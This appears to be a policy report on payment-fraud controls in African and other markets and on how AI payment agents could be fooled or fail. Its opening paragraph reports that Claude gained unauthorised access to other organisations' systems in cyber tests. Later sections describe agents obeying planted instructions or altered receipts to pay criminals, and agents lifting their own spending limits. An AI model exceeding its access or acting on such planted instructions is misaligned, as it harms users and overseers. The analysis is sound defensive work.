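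A company can miss serious incidents even when it searches carefully for them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth, from January, and discovered it only in August, when staff were collecting records for an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million records, which found no others as serious. Few payment companies could carry out a similar search, so Anthropic and AISI may look worse than organisations that have never checked.

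Location also affects whether anyone notices the harm. In Britain, a scam-checking service tested ChatGPT's answers and a national consumer protection body publicised the results. If ChatGPT sent Kenyan shoppers to a fake shop that took payment through a Till number, each victim would probably report an ordinary scam, if she reported anything, and anyone reading the reports might not connect the cases.

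### Why losses in weakly supervised markets may go unheard

None of the incidents above involves a customer's AI agent losing her money in Africa, India, Brazil or Southeast Asia. These cases are too few to show that such losses are rare. We should distinguish three possible explanations for hearing little about them, because their implications are very different.

The simplest explanation is that few people there let AI agents pay for them, and it is probably the main one in Kenya and South Africa so far. Safaricom's AI Pay can't make payments by itself, and South African banks were still preparing for agent payments in June 2026. But nobody publishes how much money moves through the independent connectors to M-Pesa.

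Another possibility is that agents are in use but rarely fail. Laboratory failure rates make this plausible for the best models with tight limits, but hard to believe for some of the cheap ones. The lack of reported losses adds almost no further evidence while there are so few payments.

Poor reporting could hide many AI failures. Suppose AI agents made 1,000 payments a day in Kenya, averaging 1,000 shillings each, and one in 1,000 went wrong. That would be 365 bad payments a year. If 43% of the people affected sought redress, as in the 2025 survey, they would make about 157 complaints, mixed in with complaints about other wrong transfers and with nothing to identify them as AI failures. The total loss would be 365,000 shillings, less than police say one SIM-swap victim lost in the June 2026 case.

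Ghana's experience suggests that a large outage would not stay hidden, since the public knew within days. Thousands of small misdirected payments would be much easier to miss.

Payment companies could test the first explanation by requiring developers to label payments that an AI agent starts and publishing the totals. Survey researchers could test the third by asking people who had lost money to fraud whether software chose the payee or sent the payment. The 2025 Kenyan survey reached about 140 fraud victims. If none of 140 such victims mentioned an AI agent, agents would probably be involved in less than about 2% of fraud cases, provided that the victims knew when one was involved.

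## Controls that were followed by less fraud

Reported losses from digital payment fraud in Nigeria halved in 2025, but one very large theft in 2024 accounts for the whole drop. The central bank partly credits the linking of customers' bank and national identity numbers. Checks for a recent SIM swap are better supported, though much of the evidence comes from people who helped introduce or promote them.

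### Nigeria's identity numbers

Nigerian bank customers have a bank verification number (BVN), which identifies them by fingerprints and face at every bank. The national identity number (NIN) comes from the government's own register. Checking one number against the other makes it harder to open an account in a false name, which a thief could use to receive stolen money without being traced.

In 2023, the central bank began requiring a BVN or NIN to open an account, according to Legit.ng's *Yahoo Boys in Trouble*. The newspaper Leadership reports that the number of accounts tied to a BVN rose from 297 million to 369 million in 2025.

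The table uses the central bank's figures as reported in Techeconomy's *Inside CBN's PSV 2028* (2026). The last column is the amount lost divided by the amount attempted.

| Year | Attempted fraud (₦ billion) | Lost (₦ billion) | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 13.26 | 11.61 | 88% |
| 2021 | 14.48 | 12.77 | 88% |
| 2022 | 16.41 | 14.32 | 87% |
| 2023 | 19.72 | 17.67 | 90% |
| 2024 | 86.36 | 52.26 | 61% |
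| 2025 | 37.57 | 25.85 | 69% |

The central bank attributes the 2024 spike mainly to an internal fraud of ₦30 billion at one institution. Premier Oiwoh of NIBSS, the interbank payment company, puts it at ₦31.1 billion, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Digital payment fraud drops 51% to N25.85b, Lagos accounts for 63%*. Without that theft, 2024 losses would have been ₦21 billion to ₦22 billion. Total losses would then have risen by 16% to 22% in 2025, and the average loss per case would have risen from just over ₦300,000 to ₦383,000. Thefts this large are so rare that the absence of one in 2025 needs no explanation.

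Nigeria's fraud figures did improve in some ways. Reported cases fell from 123,918 in 2021 to 67,518 in 2025, though most of that fall had happened by 2024. Losses were 46% higher in 2025 than in 2023, but prices rose by roughly half or more over the same period, and people made more electronic payments.

The share of attempted fraud that succeeded is probably the best sign of progress. Until 2023, thieves got away with nearly 90% of the money they tried to take, compared with 69% in 2025. But institutions can only record the failed attempts they notice, so better monitoring could lower this share even if thieves took as much as before. The official figures are also somewhat inconsistent. NIBSS says joint industry action prevented about ₦20 billion of losses in 2025, but the gap between attempted and successful fraud that year was only ₦11.7 billion.

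Incomplete reporting could explain the small drop in cases in 2025. Oiwoh said fraud reporting fell by 34% in the last quarter. If the number of reported cases was the same in each of the first three quarters, and missing reports caused all of the 34% drop, the true total for the year was around 74,000, more than in 2024.

Other rules changed at about the same time. AB Magazine's *Fraud follows fintech* reports that in 2024 the central bank told NIBSS to debit banks that receive stolen money and can't prove they did due diligence. That gives a bank a strong reason to turn away suspicious customers, whether or not it has linked their identity numbers. TechCabal's *Three of Nigeria’s biggest banks lost $1.56 million to fraud in 2025* reports that the central bank also fined Access Holdings ₦138 million in 2025 for weak customer checks connected to fraud cases. The central bank's annual report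 attributes the drop in fraud to monitoring, identity linking and tighter controls together, without separating their effects, according to Arise News.

The 603% rise in fraud losses reported for the first quarter of 2025 is mostly an effect of the low starting point. FITC, a training institute that collects fraud returns from banks, recorded losses of ₦3.3 billion that quarter, up from ₦468 million a year earlier, according to GenTech News' *Banks Lost N3.3Bn to Fraud in Q1 of 2025*. The first quarter of 2024 was unusually quiet. Fintech Magazine Africa's *Nigerian Banks Lose N53.4 Billion to Cybercriminals in Nine Months* gives ₦42.8 billion for the quarter after it. The 2025 figure isn't high either, since four quarters at ₦3.3 billion would come to about ₦13 billion, half of what NIBSS reported for the year. But FITC and NIBSS must count different things, because FITC's total for the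 first nine months of 2024 is higher than NIBSS's total for the whole year.

The central bank's own publications are also inconsistent. In July 2025 the bank warned that fraud cases had risen by 45% in a year, according to Nairametrics (2026), although the NIBSS count had been falling for several years. The warning drew on a report that singled out unregulated virtual-asset platforms, and NIBSS may not count all the fraud on them.

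Linking accounts to identity numbers probably reduced some kinds of fraud, particularly those that depend on accounts in false names, but the 51% fall is almost no evidence of this. NIBSS could find better evidence in its own data by checking whether stolen money became less likely to reach accounts after banks linked them.

### Checking for a recent SIM swap

A bank that texts a one-time code to a customer normally can't tell if a thief has moved her number to another SIM card. Banks and phone companies in Mozambique solved this with an automatic query. When a customer makes a payment, her bank asks the phone company whether her number has changed SIM cards in the last 48 hours. If it has, the bank can hold the payment and ask for more proof. The victim usually notices within minutes that her phone has lost service, so the delay gives her time to report the theft.

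The check also works when a corrupt employee carried out the swap, because it tests only whether the SIM card changed. This is useful in Kenya, where Safaricom's security chief, Nicholas Mulila, has said the company's biggest leaks are internal, according to Commsrisk.

A security researcher told ITWeb that SIM-swap fraud in Mozambique fell by 60% in one month and practically disappeared within six. A Mozambican official said in a WIRED article carried by MacSurfer that it fell to "nearly zero overnight" at the country's largest bank. The bank had previously seen more than 17 such frauds a month, according to The Loop's *The SIM swap fix that the US isn’t using* (2019), so chance can't explain the drop.

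Public pressure might explain the fall in fraud. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reported that the fraud was widely covered in the national news and that people were asking whether banks and phone companies were colluding with the thieves. Phone companies may have become stricter about replacing SIM cards for that reason alone. The check is still the most likely cause because fraud fell so quickly. The main weakness in the evidence is that these accounts all have links to Kaspersky or its annual conference, and nobody seems to have published monthly figures.

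Commsrisk's *The 6-Year Anniversary of the First Kenyan SIM Swap API* describes a similar service that Safaricom offers to Kenyan banks. According to early publicity, the service cut attempted fraud by more than 75%, again with no starting number given.

In South Africa, which has a longer record, mobile banking frauds involving a SIM swap fell by at least 71% between 2018 and 2025. "Mobile banking" here means text menus, not apps. Banks counted 11,077 of these frauds in 2018, three times as many as the year before, according to BusinessLIVE's *Mobile fraud with SIM swap surges 200%* (2019). For 2025, TechCentral reports 110,074 digital banking fraud investigations, of which 97,555 involved apps and 9,354 involved internet banking on a computer. That leaves 3,165 for mobile banking, and the 71% figure assumes that all of them involved a SIM swap.

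Some South African companies were using SIM-swap checks by 2019, so the checks may well have contributed to the decline. But customers have also moved from text menus to apps. A criminal with a stolen number can sometimes get into an app too, and the count of 3,165 wouldn't include those cases.

Total losses to digital banking fraud still rose, with customers' claims increasing from 1.09 billion rand in 2023 to 2.4 billion in 2025. SABRIC, the banks' crime information centre, attributes more than 70% of the 2025 losses to banking apps. In a typical case, a caller poses as the bank and persuades the customer to move her money to a "safe account". She makes the payment from her own phone with her own SIM card, so a SIM-swap check does not detect the fraud.

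### Scam Signal and "suspected" fraud

Scam Signal is meant for these calls. While a customer is making a payment, her bank gets information from the phone network, such as whether she is on a call. If the pattern looks like a scam, the bank can block the payment or warn her.

GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025) reports "improved detection rates of up to 40%" in Britain and a false positive rate of 3:1, which presumably means that three honest payments were flagged for every scam. The 40% could be a relative improvement or a rise in percentage points. If a bank used to catch 30 scams in 100, it would now catch 42 in the first case and 70 in the second. "Up to" also suggests that 40% is the best result, not the average.

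FICO, the analytics company whose software delivers the service, makes the stronger claim that 41% fewer people were scammed and losses were 44% lower at the British banks using it. Neither FICO nor the GSMA describes a comparison group, and both have an interest in good numbers, since the GSMA represents the phone companies that supply the data. Across Britain, losses to authorised payment fraud fell only about 2% in 2024, to £451 million. This doesn't refute the claims, because only some banks use the service.

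South Africa was the second country to get Scam Signal. Gorman, in *Scam Signal launches in South Africa to tackle APP fraud*, says it went live there in October 2025 but gives results only for Britain. Scam Signal ran for at most three months of the year in which claims rose by 29%, so we can learn very little about its effect from that increase. Even the 2026 totals will be hard to interpret. Each bank could learn more by comparing customers whose phone company supplies the signal with customers whose phone company doesn't, if there are enough of the latter.

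Scam Signal would probably do little for someone whose AI agent gets a false invoice, because there is no phone call to detect and the owner may be asleep when the agent pays.

South African controls seem to be working well, judging by one figure from a credit bureau. TransUnion's *H2 2025 Update* (2025) reports that suspected digital fraud fell from 4.3% of transactions in the first half of 2022 to 2.1% in the first half of 2025, and calls this one of the region's strongest improvements in fraud prevention.

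The update doesn't define "suspected". In its press releases, TransUnion usually counts a transaction as suspected fraud if a business client rejected it for signs of fraud or for breaking company policy, or later found that it was fraudulent or broke the policy. The rate can therefore include transactions that cost nobody money, and it misses fraud that looked normal. It can also fall without any change in crime. If honest transactions doubled and suspicious ones stayed the same, 4.3% would become 2.2%.

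TransUnion's later, more cautious *H1 2026 Update* (2026) warns that lower headline rates are masking fewer but more damaging schemes that are harder to detect. This fits the banks' figures, in which losses more than doubled in two years. A fraudulent payment often looks ordinary when the customer approves it herself.

### Payee names, limits and delays

Hakikisha, Safaricom's display of the payee's name, may expose a fraudster who claims to be a company but uses an account in a private person's name. It doesn't help if the fraudster has registered the account under a plausible name or has a story ready to explain why the names differ.

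There seem to be no figures for fraud in Kenya before and after Hakikisha. Britain's largest banks introduced a name check in 2020, and losses to authorised payment fraud then rose from about £420 million that year to £580 million in 2021. The pandemic was moving a lot of shopping and work online, so the check may have prevented a larger rise.

The South African bank Capitec warns customers when the receiving account looks risky. According to ITWeb, the bank says its tools stopped over 23,000 scam payments worth more than 200 million rand. That is about 8,700 rand per payment, well below the average digital banking claim of 21,865 rand. The bank's totals overstate the fraud prevented if some of the stopped payments were not scams, or if some customers went on to pay the criminal another way.

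Nigeria has recently relied more on limits. Under the central bank's 2026 guidance, a customer can use her banking app on only one device at a time. After she activates it on a new device, she can send at most ₦20,000 (about $15) in the first 24 hours. The normal ceiling for individuals is ₦25 million, but she can set a lower limit for instant transfers or switch them off completely, as Rapheal reports.

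If a thief activates the app on his own phone and the account holds ₦500,000, a customer who notices within a day loses at most ₦20,000, or 4% of her balance. A poorer customer with ₦15,000 could still lose everything. The ₦20,000 limit does not protect a customer when a fraudster persuades her to pay from her usual phone. The rules are also too new to compare losses before and after.

These rules could also affect AI agents by accident. If an agent operates a banking app from a remote server, the server would probably count as a new device, and activating the app there would deactivate it on the customer's phone. An agent that sends payments through a separate interface might avoid the rule.

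Ghana's 2019 payments law requires a longer delay after a SIM replacement. The company must deactivate the customer's mobile money account for two days, unless she shows valid identification sooner. MyJoyOnline reports that SIM-swap fraud still cost 4.6 million cedis in 2023, about 5% of the 88 million cedis lost to all reported fraud. Without figures from before 2019, we can't tell whether the delay helped. The central bank was still directing companies to comply several years after the law passed, so some may have ignored it.

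At Safaricom's reported rate of 40 fraudulent swaps in 750,000, a delay like this on every replaced SIM card would inconvenience nearly 19,000 honest customers for each fraud, or about 1,900 if the true rate is ten times higher. Letting customers end the delay by showing an ID card reduces the inconvenience, but some thieves used a forged ID to get the SIM card in the first place. Mozambique's approach seems better, since the bank only has to delay payments attempted soon after a swap.

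### Refunds and recall

Anuforo points out that falling losses don't show how many victims got their money back. Published totals often can't show this. SABRIC's *Annual Crime Statistics Report 2023* (2024), for example, gives South African fraud losses as gross figures, so returning more money to victims wouldn't lower them.

Since November 2021, fraud victims in Brazil have had 80 days to ask their bank to recall a payment made through Pix, the central bank's instant payment service. The victim's bank alerts the bank that received the money, which freezes whatever is left in the recipient's account while both banks investigate. If they agree that it was fraud, the victim gets the frozen money back.

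The mechanism originally covered only the first account that received the money, and thieves quickly learned to pass it on. Victims generally recovered around a tenth of what they claimed, or less. Brazil has since extended the mechanism so that banks can follow the money through further accounts, and the extension became mandatory in February 2026. This should help when a thief moves money between banks, but not once he has withdrawn it.

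British banks have to refund many fraud victims from their own money, so the share of losses that victims get back depends much less on how fast the banks act. Under a voluntary code, banks returned roughly 60% of losses to authorised payment fraud. Since the compulsory scheme began in October 2024, they have returned nearly 90% of losses in the cases it covers. The percentages aren't quite comparable because the second excludes losses outside the scheme, such as those from most international payments.

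It is much less clear whether compulsory refunds reduced fraud. In the first half of 2025, the number of British cases fell, but the amount lost rose by about 12%. The scheme splits the cost between the sending and receiving banks, which gives both a reason to improve their controls, but customers may take less care if they expect a refund. Even if those effects cancel out, victims' remaining losses fall by three-quarters when the share they recover rises from 60% to 90%.

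India limits refunds mainly to payments that the customer didn't authorise. Under a 2017 Reserve Bank rule, a customer bears none of the loss if a third party was to blame and she reports the fraud within three working days. The bank must credit her account within ten working days of the report. A customer who paid because a caller persuaded her to gets no such protection. There seems to be no published figure for the share of losses recovered under the rule.

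Nigeria's draft refund rules of November 2025 would apply to people tricked into sending money. An institution with poor fraud detection that fails to flag or freeze stolen money would have to cover the full amount, and institutions would have to send quarterly figures on this kind of fraud to the Central Bank of Nigeria. The rules don't seem to have been finalized, so there is no figure for the share of stolen money recovered under them.

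### Shared fraud detection and disputes

A criminal can use one account to collect money from victims at five different banks. Each victim's bank sees only one ordinary payment, but a service that monitors payments from all five can detect the pattern. A shared dispute service could let a small mobile money company pass a complaint to the right institution without building its own system.

Whitehead (2026) reports a plan of this kind in *MasterCard Adds AI Payment Protection*. In October 2026 Mastercard said it would offer AI fraud detection and dispute resolution with the Mojaloop Foundation and AfricaNenda. Mojaloop develops free software for connecting banks and mobile money services, and AfricaNenda promotes instant payments in Africa. Whitehead considers dispute resolution the more significant part, which seems right given how few victims in Kenya and Uganda recover money by complaining.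 The plan has no results yet, and its value to victims will depend on whether institutions have to answer complaints by a deadline and whether anyone can make them pay.

Banks share information through South Africa's Banking Industry Anti-Scam Centre to trace and hold suspicious money before criminals withdraw it or convert it to cryptocurrency. BusinessTech's *R2.4 billion stolen from South Africans* (2026) reports that the centre has made tracing faster, but that SABRIC thinks it needs more scale, coverage and automation before it can materially reduce losses. SABRIC's assessment is fairly credible because it set up the centre for the banks and has no obvious reason to play down its success.

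Shared fraud detection would probably help most in countries like Nigeria, where many institutions handle payments. In Kenya, Safaricom already sees both sides of most mobile money transfers through M-Pesa, so a shared service without M-Pesa would miss most of the market.

### Scoped authority for AI agents

Scoped authority limits how much an AI agent can lose, even if someone fools it. The shop owner with the water bill of 1,240 shillings, for example, might allow her agent to pay only the water company's PayBill number, at most 1,500 shillings, once a month until December. If the agent then follows a planted instruction to pay a criminal, Safaricom's computers block the payment. She can overpay the water company by at most 260 shillings, which it will probably credit to her next bill.

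Developers usually enforce such limits by combining spending caps, payment tokens and signed mandates. Tokens like Visa's are much less profitable to steal than card details, and mandates like those in Google's payment protocol record what the customer asked for. Developers also ask the customer to confirm unusual payments and payments to new payees.

Researchers have tested some of these controls separately in the laboratory. Signatures alone didn't protect the agent, and spending limits failed when the agent could lift them itself. Simple checks outside the model and written instructions about when to ask the user worked better.

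OpenAI's test of such instructions measured whether the model asks the customer for approval, but not whether the customer reads the request. Someone who approves twenty harmless prompts a week may well approve the twenty-first without reading it. A payment company could measure this cheaply by sending volunteers realistic prompts, changing the payee in a few, and counting how many people notice. Nobody seems to have tested a complete package of limits with real customers over several months. In EconoTimes's account, the Nigerian officials who urged banks to restrict AI agents cited no such test.

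British open banking, which lets an outside company's software start a payment from a customer's bank account, is a partial precedent. *Financial Crime in Open Banking* (OBL, 2025) reports that fraud affected 0.013% of these payments in the first half of 2025, compared with 0.045% across the wider industry. So letting outside software start payments doesn't have to mean more fraud. But the customer normally approves each payment in her own bank's app, and people may use open banking for safer purposes, such as paying a credit card bill. The figure is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has standing permission to pay and chooses the payee itself.

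### Which controls need an active regulator

The table lists the controls in order of how much they depend on a regulator, from least to most. The order is a judgement, and some neighbouring rows could easily swap places.

| Control | Who has to act | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoped authority for AI agents | The payment company | Laboratory tests of separate parts |
| Payee names and risky-account warnings | The payment company, if it can identify the receiving account | One bank's own count of payments stopped |
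| SIM-swap checks | Banks and phone companies, by agreement | Large falls in Mozambique, from connected sources |
| Scam Signal | Several phone companies and banks | Suppliers' claims from Britain |
| Shared detection and disputes | Most institutions in the market | No measured fall in losses |
| Delays and limits after a SIM or device change | Each company, but usually under a rule | No usable comparison of before and after |
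| Linked identity numbers | The government and the central bank | A fall in losses that one theft explains |
| Refunds from companies' own money | A regulator or court that can compel payment | A higher recovery share in Britain, no clear fall in fraud |

Scoped authority comes first because a payment company can enforce it alone and has some reason to do so. Customers who lose money may stop using the service. M-PESA Ratiba already fixes the payee and amount of a standing order, and this didn't require a rule about AI. But an independent developer may prefer looser limits because they make the agent more useful, and can remove a safeguard as easily as add one.

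SIM-swap checks require companies to cooperate. Mozambican companies did so when the fraud threatened their reputations, but elsewhere a regulator may have to bring companies together. *Security recommendations to protect against DFS SIM related risks* (2022), from the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, recommends a formal agreement on SIM swaps between the telecoms regulator and the central bank. That takes some staff time, but far less than investigating individual frauds.

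Delays rank lower because a company that introduces one annoys its customers while its competitors don't annoy theirs. Refunds come last because a company that pays them voluntarily loses money on each one. Under Britain's voluntary code, the share refunded varied widely from bank to bank.

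## Three AI agent failures traced from payment to redress

How much a control is worth depends on how long a failure would otherwise last and how much of the money would come back. The loss formula combines the two:

loss left with customers = payments per day × share that go wrong × average amount × days to stop × (1 − recovery share)

Suppose a million Kenyans each make ten payments per 30-day month through the same AI agent, or about 333,000 payments a day. If a fault misdirects 1% of these payments, and each is for KSh 1,000, about KSh 3.3 million goes to the wrong payees every day.

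| | Victims recover 80% | Victims recover 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stopped in 2 days** | KSh 1.3 million lost | KSh 6 million lost |
| **Stopped in 30 days** | KSh 20 million lost | KSh 90 million lost |

The same fault costs customers 67.5 times as much in the worst case as in the best. The longer duration multiplies the loss by 15, and the lower recovery share multiplies it by another 4.5.

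The amounts are fairly realistic. Wakoba reports that M-Pesa handled 46.4 billion transactions worth KSh 41.7 trillion in the year to March 2026, or about KSh 900 each. Active customers averaged roughly 100 transactions a month, so ten a month through an AI agent would be a small share. The 1% is a guess, since nobody has measured how often such payments go wrong.

A fault this large, misdirecting about 3,300 payments a day, would probably not last 30 days. Safaricom gets about 4,000 requests a day to reverse payments, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom’s big fix*. If 43% of the people affected complained, as in the 2025 Kenyan survey, reversal requests would rise by more than a third, and somebody at Safaricom should notice within days.

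Smaller faults are harder to find. If only one payment in 10,000 went wrong, there would be about 14 extra requests a day, too few to stand out. Over a year, that fault would misdirect KSh 12 million, nearly twice as much as the larger fault would if that fault were stopped in two days.

The three failures below are hypothetical. In the tables, "documented" means the step has happened in similar cases or a company's published terms describe it. "Inferred" means the step follows from laboratory tests or from how M-Pesa works, and "unknown" means no public information confirms it or rules it out.

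### An altered receipt

A shop owner lets an AI agent pay her suppliers without asking her each time. A criminal sends her a photo of a KSh 8,000 receipt from her usual bakery, with the bakery's Till number replaced by his own. This case assumes a more autonomous product than today's AI Pay, which would still require her to enter her PIN.

| Step | Who could notice | Who could halt it | Record | Who bears the loss | Status |
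| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The criminal sends the altered receipt | The owner, if she compares it with an old one | The owner | The photo | Nobody yet | Inferred |
| The agent accepts the new Till number | The developer's software, if it checks past payments | The developer, by requiring approval for new payees | The agent's log, if it has one | Nobody yet | Inferred |
| Safaricom makes the payment | The owner, from the confirmation text | Safaricom, if it enforces a list of payees | Ledger entry and receipt number | The owner | Documented for ordinary payments |
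| The criminal withdraws the money | Safaricom or the receiving bank | Either, by freezing his account | Withdrawal record | The owner | Documented in other frauds |
| The bakery asks for its money | The bakery and the owner | Nobody, if the money has gone | The unpaid bill | The owner, who still owes the bakery | Inferred |
| The owner asks for a refund | Safaricom or the bank | – | Her complaint | Probably the owner | Unknown when an AI agent paid |

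This fraud would be easiest to stop before the payment. TechTrendsKE's *How Safaricom Is Building for Automated Commerce* (2026) reports a design described by Mike Muruki of the payments company Cellulant. The AI system turns the user's wishes into tasks, and a separate layer limits what the system may do before the payment goes through. A rule in that layer that the bakery's money goes only to its usual Till would block this payment, however convincing the receipt was.

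Showing the payee's name before a payment goes through might also help. Safaricom's Hakikisha feature, which does this, originally gave customers 15 seconds to cancel by dialling a number, and many didn't understand what to do. After Safaricom replaced this with a yes-or-no question, daily reversal requests fell from 12,000 to 4,000, TechCabal reports. An AI agent that pays on its own may skip this question. Software could compare the name with the one on earlier bills, perhaps more reliably than a busy shopkeeper, but only if Safaricom supplies the name before the payment and the developer builds in the check.

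The confirmation text is an unreliable warning here. The owner expected to pay the bakery KSh 8,000, so she may not look at the name. The text can also arrive late. TechTrendsKE's *Safaricom Confronts a Growing Backlash* reports that Safaricom has apologised for this problem.

Safaricom's *M-PESA Customer Terms & Conditions* require her to ask for a reversal within a month of the payment. If the bakery gives her a month's credit, she may find out too late. Even a prompt request can fail if the recipient disputes it or has spent the money.

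A court may be more generous. Nation's *Why banks will now pay fines for not refunding money* describes a customer who sent KSh 50,600 to the wrong Till, which paid into an account at Kingdom Bank. The account holder withdrew the money before the customer reported the mistake. In March 2024 the High Court still held the bank liable, because the bank couldn't show it had tried to recover the money from the account holder. The shop owner could use this argument if the criminal's Till paid into a bank account. If the criminal kept the money in M-Pesa and withdrew it through a cash agent, there would be no receiving bank to sue.

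New rules might eventually help her. Kenya's central bank planned to issue guidelines by the end of 2026 on compensating victims of digital fraud, according to Kinyanjui's *CBK sets timeline for digital fraud compensation rules*. Senators are also pressing for faster reversals, as Nyarangi reports in *Senators seek easy, faster reversal for money sent to wrong recipient*. It is unclear whether either change would cover a payment that software initiated.

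In Britain, the result would depend mainly on whether deceiving an AI agent counts as deceiving its user. If it does, she would have a good chance of a quick refund. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the scheme's first 18 months, firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected only 3% because the customer hadn't taken enough care.

But British firms can deduct an excess of up to £100 (around KSh 17,000) from each claim. Her KSh 8,000 is less than that, so she could get nothing back. If Kenya copied the British scheme without changing the excess, most M-Pesa payments would be too small to qualify for any refund.

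### A stolen phone number

A customer gives orders to an outside developer's AI agent through a chat account tied to her phone number. The agent has standing permission to pay anyone up to KSh 20,000 a day. At six in the evening, a criminal moves her number to his own SIM card.

| Step | Who could notice | Who could halt it | Record | Who bears the loss | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
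| Safaricom moves the number | The customer, whose phone loses service | Safaricom's staff | SIM replacement record | Nobody yet | Documented |
| The criminal enters her chat account with a one-time code | The developer, from the new device | The developer, by asking for other proof | Login record | Nobody yet | Inferred |
| He tells the agent to pay his accounts | The developer or Safaricom | Either, by blocking new payees after a SIM change | Chat history and ledger | The customer | Inferred |
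| He withdraws the cash | Safaricom or the cash agent | Safaricom, by freezing the receiving accounts | Withdrawal record | The customer | Documented in other SIM-swap frauds |
| She reports the theft | Safaricom | Safaricom can freeze her account, but may be unable to cancel the agent's access elsewhere | Call record | The customer | Unknown how the two companies would coordinate |
| She asks for a refund | Safaricom, the developer or a court | – | Her claim | Disputed | Unknown |

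A SIM-swap thief normally still needs the M-Pesa PIN, but this one doesn't, because the customer has already authorised the agent to make payments and the agent recognises her by her phone number. Agents that work this way could make SIM swaps considerably more profitable, since a thief could spend some money through every stolen number linked to one.

M-PESA Ratiba avoids this problem by requiring the PIN for each new standing order. A developer could copy this rule by letting the agent pay existing suppliers without the PIN but requiring it whenever the agent adds a payee.

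The confirmation texts go to the thief. If the customer mistakes the loss of service for a network fault and reports it at nine the next morning, the thief has had 15 hours to take her money. The daily limit resets at midnight, so he can take KSh 20,000 before midnight and another KSh 20,000 after it. Applying the same limit to any 24-hour period would halve her loss.

Safaricom is testing a tighter kind of permission for people. In January 2026 it added Shiriki Pay, which lets a customer name up to two people who can pay merchants from her balance within a monthly cap, according to TechCabal's *We tested M-PESA’s latest feature Shiriki Pay. Here’s how it works* (2026). If an AI agent had the same kind of permission with a cap of KSh 5,000, she could lose at most KSh 5,000 that month through the agent. The thief would also need a merchant account to receive the money, though he may well have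 one.

Fraud monitoring could be less useful than usual. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that AI agents can legitimately produce, within seconds, patterns that a bank would normally treat as suspicious. It suggests giving monitoring systems more context, such as the agent's identity and the user's original instruction. In this case both would look genuine, because the thief is instructing the right agent from the right number. The recent SIM change is a much better warning sign, so Safaricom would have to share it with the developer or act on it directly.

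The customer may also forget to mention the agent when she reports the theft. In January 2026 M-Pesa users complained that money was leaving their accounts for the state health insurer without a PIN prompt. According to TechCabal's *Safaricom clarifies automatic M-PESA deductions for Kenya’s health levy*, they had standing orders. Two users didn't remember setting one up, and two others had agreed during registration and later forgotten. If the developer doesn't end the thief's chat session, the thief may still be able to use the agent after the customer has her number back and Safaricom has unfrozen her account.

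Safaricom's terms disclaim liability for losses caused by a third party who passes all its identity checks. The rule that makes a customer responsible for payments made with her PIN wouldn't settle the matter, because the thief didn't enter a PIN. The High Court's June 2026 ruling against Safaricom and Diamond Trust Bank suggests that a court might still hold Safaricom responsible for the swap. The customer would have to sue, which is worth considering for KSh 40,000 but a lot of trouble. If she gave the developer her PIN, her case would be much weaker, because the terms forbid sharing it.

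A British customer would have a strong claim, because the thief gave the instruction without her consent. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require her bank to refund an unauthorised payment as soon as practicable, and no later than the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it has reason to suspect her of fraud. The bank might argue that her standing permission covered whatever the agent did, but that would mean she had agreed to let a thief use it.

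### A faulty software update

On a Monday, the developer of an AI agent with a million users installs a new model for reading receipts. The model misreads one common printed layout, so 1% of payments go to the wrong Till. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the British law firm Ashfords, lists ways such products could fail, including a model change that alters how an agent interprets instructions.

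| Step | Who could notice | Who could halt it | Record | Who bears the loss | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer installs the update | The developer's testers | The developer | Version history | Nobody yet | Inferred |
| The agent misreads receipts | The developer, if it samples payments | The developer, by restoring the old version | Photos and agent logs, if kept | Nobody yet | Inferred |
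| Safaricom makes the payments | Users, and merchants who haven't been paid | Safaricom, by blocking the developer | Ledger | Users | Inferred |
| Users ask for reversals | Safaricom, from the rise in requests | Safaricom | Complaint records | Users, until they get refunds | Documented for single payments |
| The companies trace and reverse the payments in bulk | – | – | Ledger matched with agent logs | Users whose money has gone | Unknown |
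| They decide who covers the rest | A regulator or court | – | Contracts | Disputed | Unknown |

Safaricom has already had a software fault that affected many customers. Tech-ish's *Safaricom silently deducting M-PESA balances for ‘unbilled’ Fuliza loans* (2026) reports that customers noticed unexplained deductions, often of KSh 60 to KSh 300. Safaricom told some customers that a system issue had caused it to bill overdrafts incorrectly between 26 February and 20 March 2026, and that it was correcting the balances. It apparently explained this only after they complained. The number of customers affected is unknown, and some deductions may have been for genuine debts.

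The fault lasted about 23 days by Safaricom's dates, even though the company was failing to collect money. It would have less reason to notice a fault that cost only its customers. But unpaid merchants would complain fairly soon, while people rarely complain about being charged too little. The case is weak evidence for how long misdirected payments would continue, but 30 days doesn't seem absurd.

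Safaricom could take the missing overdraft payments automatically when money arrived in a customer's account, but a customer whose payment went to the wrong Till has to ask for it back and hope the recipient hasn't spent it. The same central records could support automatic refunds, but the company needs a reason to provide them.

### Why everyone can be affected at once

Kenya had 621,389 active cash agents in March 2026, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Mobile Payments*. Each decides separately whether to overcharge a customer, so they are very unlikely to all start overcharging on the same morning. An AI agent's users usually depend on the same version of the software, so one change can affect every user's next payment.

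An average error rate can hide this danger. Suppose 1% of the million users' payments go wrong. If the errors are independent, about 3,300 payments fail each day, with little variation. If a shared fault instead misdirects every payment on one day in 100 and none on the other days, the average is the same, but KSh 333 million goes to the wrong places on that one day.

The number of misdirected payments that day would equal about 80 days of Safaricom's normal reversal requests. If staff handled them one at a time, many recipients would have spent the money before anyone reached their case. A simultaneous failure can therefore reduce the share of the money recovered as well as increase the loss.

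The misdirected payments in this case are also harder to notice than an outage, because they succeed and users get normal confirmation texts. When M-Pesa stopped working properly across Kenya on 28 October 2026, reportedly from about 2am, customers complained and Safaricom confirmed the problem the same day, according to allAfrica's *Safaricom Confirms Nationwide M-Pesa Outage* (2026).

### Central logs and a central off switch

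A developer with good records can find all the affected payments without waiting for complaints. Safaricom's ledger shows which Till received the money but not which Till was printed on the receipt, so the developer has to keep the photo, the number the model read and the software version. Ashfords would also record the user's instruction, the permissions in force, any warning signs and why the agent did or didn't ask for confirmation. These records could reveal a lot about someone's spending, so they need protection.

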